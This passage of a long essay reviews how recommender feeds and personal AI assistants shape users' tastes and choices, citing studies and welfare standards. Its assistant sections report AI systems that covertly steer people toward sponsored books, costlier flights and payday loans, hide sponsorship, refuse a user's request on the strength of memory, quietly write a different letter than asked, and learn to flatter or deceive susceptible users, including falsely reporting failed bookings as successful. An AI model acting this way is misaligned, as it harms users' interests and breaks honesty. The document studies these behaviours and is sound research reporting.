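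Kalra concludes that existing tastes drive most of this behaviour. She estimates that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16%. But she assumes in her model that tastes are fixed, so she can't test whether the personalised feed helped form them. Like the part of the X experiment that turned the algorithm off, her experiment measures the behaviour that remains after people have already used a personalised feed.

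The random feed was not neutral either. People who had previously seen very little toxic content saw about 13 toxic posts in a month, compared with 10 in the control group. If a few of them had come to enjoy these posts, the 2022 method would have classed the change as natural and therefore safe.

Other recent studies of working systems measure something close to taste, but not taste itself. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) tracks how the mix of topics and opinions in recommended videos changes over time, not how the viewer's tastes change. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which uses viewing data donated by TikTok users, reports that people like change and that their interests never settle. If that is right, a designer who wants to protect a user's initial tastes may be protecting tastes that were only temporary.

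### Changed tastes or discovered ones

Someone who trusts people's choices can reply that the user's tastes never changed. Her taste for clips was always 9, but she hadn't watched enough of them to know. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, develop this idea in a model where a consumer doesn't know her own fixed tastes and estimates them from how much she enjoys what she gets. On this reading, the 4 was a mistake that the 9 corrects, so her later choices deserve more trust than her earlier ones.

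More experience does not always bring better estimates, though. Suppose a listener thinks string quartets are worth 2 to her and film music 6, when they are really worth 5 and 3. If a playlist always pairs one of each, she expects 8 and gets 8, so she never finds out that she ranks them in the wrong order. A quartet on its own would give her 5 where she expected 2, and she would learn from it at once.

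Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can keep her buying without letting her correct them. A provider who doesn't know them can still slow her learning by favouring combinations that are already popular, or speed it up by breaking up the usual combinations. The reply is therefore strongest when the later choices follow varied experience. A user who has watched only clips for a month has little evidence about essays, so it is hard to call the fall in their value to her from 6 to 3 a discovery.

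It may also be that only the recommender learned something, as Luo and colleagues think happened in the Chinese bedtime campaign. Platform activity can look much the same in all three cases.

### Earlier tastes, later tastes or both

If tastes really do change, a designer has to decide which ones count. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight standards, using models in which a system's actions can alter how the user values things. Three of them give these results for two months of the opening example:

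| Tastes used to judge the feed | Essays | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial tastes throughout | 12 | 8 |
| Her current tastes in each month | 12 | 13 |
| Her final tastes throughout | 12 | 18 |

Judging a system by its users' final tastes has some appeal because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it also lets the system produce whatever tastes are easiest to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than helping her change her diet, and she ends up content with fast food. Training chatbots on people's approval of finished answers carries a similar risk, according to the paper.

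Judging each moment by the user's tastes at that moment seems more reasonable, because the person living through it is the judge. But over a long enough period, this standard also rewards influencing users whenever the changed user is easier to please. In another example, Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. The first one he sees counts as −100 and each later one as +100, so his total becomes positive with the third, and the standard then favours converting him.

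Using initial tastes as the standard would protect Bob, unless he already believed conspiracy theories when he started using the system. It would then keep recommending them, and would steer him back if he began to doubt them. Most people whose tastes a platform could record today have used ranked feeds for years, so earlier recommenders may have partly shaped their "initial" tastes. The standard can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character the paper adapts from Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his initial tastes would keep encouraging him to become one.

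The most cautious standard requires a system to do at least as well as no system by every set of tastes the user has or might come to have. Suppose that without a recommender she would see half essays and half clips. Over two months, that mix is worth 10 by her initial tastes and 12 by the tastes that clips create, so the system must at least match both values. More essays would lower the second value and more clips would lower the first, so the system cannot change the balance between them. It could add a documentary that is better than the mix by both sets of tastes. But where tastes conflict sharply, the standard might prevent the system from doing anything.

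The remaining standards have similar problems. For example, if a system is judged by the tastes a user would have developed without it, it can't help her develop better ones. Using one "correct" set of tastes instead requires someone to say which set that is. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every standard they examined either permits unwelcome influence or is too cautious to be practical.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise for large personal decisions such as choosing a career: give some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest weighted average rating. With essays, the user's earlier and later selves both rate her feed at 6. With clips, her earlier self rates it at 4 and her later self at 9. Essays therefore win only if her earlier self gets more than 60% of the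 weight. Pettigrew allows people a range of weights, which is reasonable when someone is planning her own life, but a company that set the weights for her could justify either feed. Averaging also assumes that a 9 on her later scale means as much as a 9 on her earlier one, which is as hard to establish as a comparison between two people.

### Learning to like difficult music

The same four numbers can describe a different case, in which the essays are pop songs that a listener has known for years and the clips are Bartók's string quartets, which many people find harsh at first. After a month of Bartók, she values a song at 3 and a quartet at 9. The verdict under every standard is the same as before, but many people who would object to the month of clips would welcome the month of Bartók. The 2024 paper notes that retelling an example in this way can reverse our judgement of it without altering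 the mathematics. Whether a change is welcome must therefore depend on something that the numbers don't measure.

One possible test is how a person's tastes changed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster analyses adaptive preferences using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, but he doesn't realise that this is the reason. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately shaping one's own desires and from learning through experience. Learned preferences tend to last when a person's options change again, whereas the fox might want the grapes again if he could reach them.

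The user may have lost interest in essays because the platform stopped showing them, which would be a case of sour grapes. The platform could test this by bringing essays back for a month. If she valued them at 6 again, her low opinion probably depended on their absence. The rise of clips from 4 to 9 needs another explanation, such as habit. The Bartók listener has probably learned something, because she can now follow a quartet that used to sound like noise. She is likely to keep that ability if she goes back to pop.

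Another possible standard is whether she wanted her tastes to change. Ashton and Franklin object to safe shifts because a penalty on departures from a random feed would also block changes that users want. They would have the recommender follow her meta-preferences, such as a wish to like Bartók. She may also care how the change happens. She might be happy to listen repeatedly with a commentary, but not to have the app quietly hide everything else. A guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily involve a wish to change, since someone can be a little ashamed of enjoying clips without wanting to stop enjoying them.

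Meta-preferences let us distinguish the two stories, which we could not do from the numbers, provided that the user does not want to become someone who prefers clips. But acting on them does not guarantee a good result. The listener might spend a year on Bartók and still hate it, much as Derek would hate being a poet, so she needs to be able to stop.

A feed may also change a user's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about what tastes to have. After a month of clips, she may decide that essays are pretentious and be glad to have lost interest in them. The change is welcome by her later meta-preferences but not by her earlier ones, so we still have to decide which should set the standard. We could ask how she wants her meta-preferences to change, but the same problem arises for that preference and for every higher one.

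Ashton and Franklin point out that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. A designer could therefore ask people whether they approve of a change, both before it and some months after, preferably away from the platform, and count it as welcome only if they approve both times. This test requires unanimity only about the change, not about every song and clip, so it is much less restrictive. It would allow the month of Bartók and reject the month of clips. It would also reject some good changes, such as getting a teenager to like poetry when he scorns it and would have refused the attempt.

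### What each view of welfare can settle

When users are discovering tastes they already had, someone who relies on revealed preference has good reason to trust the choices those users make after varied experience. But if their tastes have changed, their choices before and after the change are equally their own, and nothing in their behaviour ranks one set above the other.

The considered-preference view goes further, because a user can reflect on her tastes and on how she got them. If she learns that she lost interest in essays only because the app stopped showing them, she might discount the change. The view does not settle which tastes should count when the feed has shaped the values she uses to reflect, or when her earlier and later selves would still disagree after careful thought.

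An objective list doesn't depend on her tastes, so it can rank the two outcomes. If essays add to her knowledge and clips cost her sleep, she is worse off in those respects with the clips, however much she enjoys them. Effects on other people count too, so a new taste for abusing Muslims is bad even if the person who has it enjoys it. The list is less useful for choosing between Bartók and jazz, where neither taste is clearly better for her. It also gives the most power to whoever writes it, since a platform could then cultivate tastes as well as overrule them.

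A defender of autonomy would mainly ask whether the user had control over the change in her tastes. Offering her a month of Bartók respects her autonomy if the app explains the purpose and lets her leave, whichever music she ends up preferring. Slowly replacing the essays in her feed with clips does not, even if she is grateful. This test settles many cases without ranking any tastes. But every feed probably affects what people come to like, and most people will never choose how their tastes should develop, so the designer still has to decide what a new user sees on her first day.

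## How personal AI assistants steer choices that feel free

A feed influences people mainly through what it shows them and in what order, but a personal AI assistant can also argue for a particular choice. In one experiment, a participant told a shopping assistant that they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant had instructions to promote Haruki Murakami's *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, over his *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky. The assistant conceded that a fantasy reader might lean towards *Kafka*, then asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something different. When the participant agreed, it praised their adventurous spirit and recommended *Norwegian Wood*, without needing to say anything false about either book.

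An assistant shows fewer alternatives than a feed, can draw on its memory of the user, and may book or buy things for her. If it has answered her questions about recipes and tax forms well, she may trust it about purchases too.

### Steering people towards a book

The conversation about Murakami comes from *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, by Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024). In their experiment, 528 people in Britain chatted for up to ten minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4, then said which of the two novels they would buy. The researchers randomly varied which book the assistant promoted and instructed the assistant not to lie. Switching the promoted book changed the choices of about 36% of participants.

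That figure comes from comparing steering towards one book with steering towards the other. The experiment had no neutral assistant. If a neutral one would have produced results in between, steering changed about 18% of choices, averaged across the two directions. The purchase was also hypothetical, and the researchers had picked two books with similar prices and ratings, so participants had little reason to resist.

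Despite the paper's title, about 61% of participants said afterwards that the assistant had tried to influence them. The instructions had warned them that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed it, and there was only weak evidence that it affected the rest more.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a much larger catalogue and a real reward. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one of nearly 5,500 books to receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books that participants saw as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

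| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

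Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The last column gives the share of a participant's named books that were actually sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

If participants had picked at random, 20% would have chosen a sponsored book, so a high position alone had little effect. Switching from search to chat also made no significant difference, but telling the model to persuade had a large effect.

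The models did this by praising sponsored books and disparaging the others, and only rarely by making things up. They added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and often gave unsponsored books only a brief, flat description. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did these things. This doesn't prove that the techniques caused the choice, because the models decided when to use them.

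A "Sponsored" label on a kettle at the top of a page would largely resolve Susser and colleagues' complaint about hidden influence. In this study, participants could see from the labels which books had sponsors, but not that the assistant's doubts about the other books also served those sponsors. Participants who saw labels and a warning chose a sponsored book 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall of about 12 points, so labels may still help somewhat. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks later than the unlabelled one.

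It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. In every group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced participants.

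That offers a defender of revealed preference only some comfort, because the experiment measures how far a model can redirect choices, not how much users would lose if it did. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no worse than the others, and participants paid nothing for them. Real sponsors' products may be more expensive or worse. Participants enjoyed the chat more than the search page, but were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

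An assistant can have a large effect on a market even if it is no more persuasive than a human salesperson, because it can talk to millions of people at once. A shop can't afford a skilled salesperson for every visitor to its website. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a 2023 review of 121 randomised trials in which AI was about as persuasive as people, and a later review of eight studies that found no significant difference overall.

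### Arguments built on personal information

In June 2026, ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" that personalise its answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether such information changes decisions when the advice stays the same. In the study, 240 Americans who had invested before ranked three real but anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed their ranking with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, and then ranked the companies again.

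The researchers had assigned the assistant a ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, and it presented this ranking as its own judgement. Two features varied independently, giving four groups of 60:

- Style: the assistant either matched its tone to the participant's personality or wrote plainly.
- Context: it either tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, household, income and values or left these out.

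Someone who valued security might hear that she would rather own something that lasts than make a quick profit. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments were the same in all four groups.

| Outcome | Without personal context | With personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the assistant's ranking (maximum 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
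| Shift in willingness to invest towards the assistant's ranking (points) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the assistant (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought its ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Personal context changed how people ranked the companies, but not how likely they said they were to invest in each one. For that reason, and because participants weren't risking any money, its effect on actual investments could be smaller than the first row suggests. Matching the assistant's style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on any decision. Even with neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking after the conversation.

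Participants who received arguments based on their own circumstances felt more influenced, so they were at least partly aware of the influence. But Rahman and colleagues found no significant change in how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy participants thought the assistant was. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the effect. In an exploratory analysis, less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones.

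People's sense of autonomy can also fall when the assistant has no position to promote. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people write argumentative essays based on two articles with opposing views. The AI based its writing suggestions only on passages the participants had highlighted for 24 of them, and on the full articles for the other 22. The first group highlighted more and read for longer, but edited their essays less and reported less autonomy and ownership of the result.

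This result is surprising because the suggestions came from passages the writers had chosen themselves. Qin and colleagues think the writers had begun highlighting to give the AI material instead of to understand the text. The sample was small, and the personalised suggestions had less material to draw on, which could account for some of the difference. The study concerns how people worked and felt, and is not evidence that the AI changed their opinions. In the investment experiment, the pattern was nearly reversed, as people's decisions changed but their opinion of the assistant did not. A study that tests only for effects on people's decisions, or only for effects on their experience, could therefore easily miss the other kind.

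### When memory overrides an instruction

An assistant's memory is useful as long as the user still wants what she wanted before. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studies cases where what the user wants has changed. One of the paper's 118 public reports of problems with AI systems describes a user who asked for one more image prompt as a "final attempt". The assistant listed the user's earlier "final attempts" from that day, called the request procrastination and refused.

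An assistant can also carry out a different instruction from the one it received, which is less obvious than a refusal. In an experiment with 360 participants, Yang compared an assistant that openly resisted an instruction to cancel an arrangement with one that wrote a letter suspending it instead. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people sent a letter, but those who did sent the one they had asked for. When the assistant substituted the suspension letter, nearly as many people as usual completed the task, and 75.0% sent the assistant's version.

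Some of the people who sent the suspension letter may have decided that suspending was better than cancelling. But 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. They had the final say and could have read the letter more carefully, yet they did something they had not chosen. A company that counted completed tasks would have recorded all 11 as successes.

### Which side models take when a sponsor pays

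A business that builds an assistant on someone else's model controls it through a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally doesn't see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a prompt to make 23 models act as travel assistants and to suggest, without insisting, that they favour airlines that paid commission. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsoring airline's flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price.

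Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The richer travellers got nothing extra for the money, so this difference seems hard to justify even if they cared less about price.

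A model can do well on one test and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the four models above, but when it suggested a sponsored alternative in a related test, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The results show how the models responded to this particular prompt and aren't evidence that any travel company uses a similar one.

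Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table* and found a simple defence. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. For two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero.

The defence works well here because the model has only two flights to compare and the table shows their prices side by side. An assistant searching thousands of flights could leave the cheapest ones out of its table. A user also has to know to ask, and someone who trusts her assistant has little reason to.

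A table would also do little for a user who needs a different kind of help. In another test, a person described money troubles to an assistant whose prompt told it to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted such a loan in 95.8% of cases, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 cases. Maier and colleagues argue that only the model's own safety training can protect users here.

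They also report that such measurements are fragile. In their first attempt, the model that judged the answers could see the tested models' private reasoning, and it counted mentions of the sponsors there as telling the user. This produced a concealment rate of 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. The exact percentages in this field are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the tested models still often recommended the sponsored flight after the errors were corrected.

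### When the assistant does the buying

In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. A shopping agent goes further if it can take a request for a stapler, choose one and pay for it. Whatever influences the agent's choice then determines which stapler the user gets, even if nobody has tried to influence the user.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what influences AI shopping agents. The shop displayed eight products in two rows, and the researchers randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three of the main models tested picked products in the top row more often. Using a logit model, the researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to pick a product there as an identical product directly below it. GPT-4.1 also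 tended to pick from the first column, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick from the right-hand side. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect.

These weaknesses differ from human ones and can change when a model is updated. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row. The agents also made mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. From the same selection of fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two models each chose it about 25% of the time. A user who asks for "a good fitness watch" may therefore get a different one depending on which company made her assistant.

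The results on advertising were more encouraging in one respect. The agents were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", so a shop might find it harder to sell its top positions to sellers. But the agents were more likely to choose products that the shop had labelled "Overall Pick", and a shop could sell that label too. Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to the agents. In a quarter of the experiments, one round of AI edits to a product's description significantly increased its sales to the agents.

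One safeguard is for the agent to ask before it acts. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in group chats rather than shopping. An agent chatted with simulated colleagues or relatives on behalf of each of 450 participants. It asked for approval before every message, only when it detected sensitive information, or never.

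People felt most in control when the agent asked only about risky messages, even though approving every message gave them more actual control. In this condition they were also better at noticing when the agent was about to reveal something private, perhaps because frequent requests teach people to click "yes". Privacy concern, trust and willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between people who approved everything and people who had no say at all.

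A shopping agent could likewise buy the usual toothpaste without asking, but stop to ask when the price has risen or the recommended brand pays commission. However, if the company earning the commission decides when the agent should stop, it has an incentive not to include commission as a reason.

### How training on approval rewards flattery

Assistants can learn to steer people even if no sponsor pays for it. Developers train them partly on human judgements of their answers, which may include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes approve of flattery or a comforting falsehood, and training then makes such answers more likely. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this habit of telling people what they want to hear.

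Suppose 2% of users love flattery and the rest dislike it. An honest answer gets approval from 70% of each group. A flattering answer gets approval from 95% of those who love flattery and 40% of those who dislike it.

| What the assistant does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 41.1% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 70.5% |

Training would soon correct an assistant that flattered everyone. But an assistant that can tell who responds to flattery gets the highest approval by flattering only those people. The average barely changes, so a developer who watched only the average would see nothing wrong.

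In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In a booking task, models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Susceptible users were probably easier to identify in the simulations than in real life, so the experiments show that the incentive to manipulate exists but don't measure how often manipulation occurs in practice.

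A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Yang reviews research suggesting that further training can reduce sycophancy, but that giving a model a profile of the user can increase it. Other work in the review found that AI companions can prolong a conversation by making emotional appeals when the user says goodbye.

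### What developers say an assistant should serve

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. This is close to the considered-preference view. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

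OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on the goals users set for themselves. Its late-2025 versions tell the assistant not to flatter users, steer them towards an agenda of its own, or encourage isolation or emotional dependence. They also tell it not to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Both documents therefore reject engagement as an objective, which few social media companies have done for their feeds.

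Published principles are evidence of a developer's aims, but its models may behave differently. In the flight test, GPT-5.1 recommended the more expensive flight half the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than a quarter of the time, after no more than a suggestion from the business. Both results are hard to reconcile with putting the user first.

The two companies have also chosen different ways to earn money. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of advertising. Maier and colleagues note that ChatGPT's advertising reportedly reached annualised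 revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. Google had already extended advertising in its AI search summaries to desktop computers in May 2025.

In the e-book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when sponsored books were listed first with neutral descriptions, and 61.2% did when the model generated arguments for them. If OpenAI keeps its promise to separate answers from advertisements, its advertisements should work more like the neutral listings. Users can't check whether OpenAI has kept it, because a biased answer looks much like an unbiased one.

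*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that a response can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user towards an action that someone has paid for. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried this with sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out. If a user asks about back pain, a suggested question about mattresses can lead her to shop for one without giving her any false information. Showing that the suggestion caused a purchase would require estimating what she would have done without it.

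### An adviser that earns from the choice

Kapoor and colleagues' "agent advocates", which serve only the user, could ignore paid positions and tell her when she would be better off buying nothing. The table experiment suggests that current models can already give a fair comparison when asked.

The difficulty is that the company providing the assistant may earn more from some choices than others. Suppose a £40 kettle would leave the user £20 better off after paying for it, while a £50 kettle would leave her only £11 better off but bring the provider £5 in commission. An assistant might score each one like this:

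score = gain to the user + weight × commission

With a weight of 0, the assistant recommends the cheaper kettle, which scores 20 against 11 for the more expensive one. With any weight above 1.8, it recommends the more expensive one. The user sees the recommendation and some good reasons for it, but not the weight. A model can acquire such a weight from its training or from a sentence in its system prompt, without an engineer writing it down.

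A provider's incentive to steer users depends partly on how it earns money. Equal percentage commissions from every seller would remove the reason to favour one brand, but not the reason to favour expensive products. A flat fee per purchase would remove both, but the provider would still earn nothing when the best advice was to buy nothing. A subscription removes these incentives, although a company that depends on renewals still has a reason to put pleasing customers ahead of helping them. People who can't or won't pay for a subscription may also be left with the assistant that has the most conflicts of interest.

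Outsiders can test for some of this. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random, so an airline's merits could not explain why models favoured it. A regulator with access to a company's system could likewise randomly change who pays and check whether the advice changes. That would be harder with a personal assistant, because its advice may depend on years of stored conversations and a tester would usually start with an empty account. If an assistant had learned to flatter or pressure only the users who respond to such tactics, a tester who didn't resemble them would see nothing unusual.

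## Do people use the controls they are given?

Users who dislike their feed can try to change it without leaving the platform. Large services offer feedback buttons, topic settings, text boxes for requests, ways to reset recommendations, and feeds that ignore a user's history. A few networks also let third parties rank the feed.

| Control | What the user can change | What the company still decides |
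|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | Her recorded reaction to one post | Which other posts count as similar, and how much the click matters |
| Topic settings | How often a listed topic appears | The list of topics, and which posts belong to each |
| Written request | Anything she can put into words | How the system interprets the request, and for how long |
| Reset | Her recorded history | The ranking objective |
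| Feed without profiling | Whether her behaviour affects the order | The rule used instead, such as date or popularity |
| Third-party feed | The ranking objective | Which posts the platform hosts and allows |

Controls higher in the table leave more decisions to the company. TikTok's topic sliders make dance or sport videos more or less frequent but can't remove them. Instagram's reset, announced in 2024, clears a user's recommendations, and the system then starts learning about them again. Users still follow the same accounts unless they unfollow them, and the X experiment suggests that these accounts can preserve much of an earlier algorithm's influence.

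Bluesky goes furthest by letting outside developers run servers that choose posts by any rule, such as every post that mentions astronomy. When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the developer's server and displays them, leaving out any that it has removed or the user has blocked. Likes and follows on Bluesky are public, so developers can use them in the ranking without special access. Users can keep several feeds as tabs and switch between them, but they still depend on developers they may know nothing about, who can change a feed's rule or stop running it.

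### Asking for less and watching more

Meta has recently added controls that accept ordinary language. It launched Your Algorithm on Instagram in December 2025, first for Reels, the app's short videos, and has since brought it to Facebook. The tool lists the user's predicted interests and lets her type in what she wants to see more or less of. Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a tool called Your Algo and also lets a user say what she wants in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". The request affects her feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own.

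These tools adjust the usual ranking rather than replace it. Meta combines the request with signals from the user's behaviour, and the two can conflict. Suppose a user asks for less true crime because it keeps her awake. The system had predicted a 60% chance that she would finish a true-crime video and a 40% chance for a cookery video. Her request multiplies the true-crime score by 0.6, which lowers it to 0.36 and puts cookery first. That night she scrolls down to a true-crime video and watches it, then two more. This raises the prediction to 70% and the adjusted score to 0.42, so true crime ranks first again even though her request still applies.

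These figures are invented, and a real system may handle the conflict differently. Someone who trusts revealed preference would say she has changed her mind. Someone who favours considered preferences would say the request is better evidence of what she wants, because she made it calmly and for a reason, and the three videos are the lapse she was trying to prevent. A defender of autonomy would want the request to stand until she withdraws it.

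A designer who gives priority to the user's request for less true crime could stop the system from learning from her true-crime views while the request is in force. This is hard because the system has to decide whether a news report about a local murder counts as true crime. Or the app could ask her after the third video whether she still wants less of it, though she would probably answer differently at midnight than at breakfast.

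The three-day limit on Dear Algo requests suits a passing interest, such as a football final. It works poorly for a lasting wish to avoid something, because the user has to keep repeating the request while her viewing history can continue to influence her feed.

### Tests of YouTube's buttons

The best-known tests of such controls concern YouTube and predate Meta's tools. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the non-profit Mozilla recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four signals or none, depending on the volunteer's group. The researchers then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones across the groups.

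| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no signal |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. YouTube responded that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That may be a good reason not to narrow people's feeds by default, but it is a weaker reason to override someone who has asked to stop seeing something.

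Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then used a single method repeatedly on each account to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. Neither watching the videos nor rejecting them had much effect on the recommendations YouTube displays beside a playing video.

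The 11% and 88% figures can't be compared directly because the two studies measured different things. The automated accounts did little except persistently reject the topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally, and some of what they watched may have counteracted their clicks. The results suggest that the button can work for the few people who are persistent and consistent.

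Researchers could test Meta's written requests in a similar way. They would give pairs of automated accounts the same history and have one account in each pair ask for less of a topic. Both would then watch the same few videos on that topic. The daily difference between their feeds would show how much weight a request has relative to viewing behaviour and how quickly its effect fades.

### Explanations for low use

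Take-up varies with the control. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who knew about it, about 83% had used it, or roughly 46% of the whole sample. Far fewer people seem to want to turn recommendations off. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would do so, according to Head Topics' *Australia Mandates Social Media Opt-Out From Algorithms*. That figure measures intention, and people often don't change settings they say they would change. Still, it is close to the 24% of participants in the X experiment who were already using the chronological feed.

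The simplest explanation is that most people are content. The survey gives this some support, since four in five respondents did not say they would switch recommendations off when asked. But a person can want recommendations and still dislike the ones she gets, so her willingness to leave them on is little evidence that she is happy with the ranking objective.

People may also keep whatever they start with. If so, a platform could change the default feed and most users would stay with the new one. Other users may never find the setting, like the 44% who had not heard of YouTube's button. Others may have tried a control, seen the same videos the next day and given up, which is reasonable given Mozilla's results.

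Some people may ignore the settings because they influence their recommendations in another way. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reviews research on users who deliberately like, comment on or watch more of something than they want to at that moment, so that the system will show them more of it later. Counting how many people open the settings menu would miss this form of control. This behaviour also makes preferences harder to infer from clicks, because some clicks are meant to change later recommendations.

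A platform could separate these explanations with two tests. Suppose 5% of users have turned recommendations off in a settings menu. The platform shows a random group a prompt that describes both feeds fairly, and 20% of them choose the feed without recommendations. The extra 15 points are people who preferred that feed but hadn't chosen it because the setting was hidden. The platform then starts another random group on the feed without recommendations, with an obvious button for switching back. If 80% switch within a month, most people want recommendations, but if only 30% do, inertia explains much of their apparent contentment. Neither test would show whether people wanted a better ranking that they hadn't been offered.

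### The legal right to a feed without profiling

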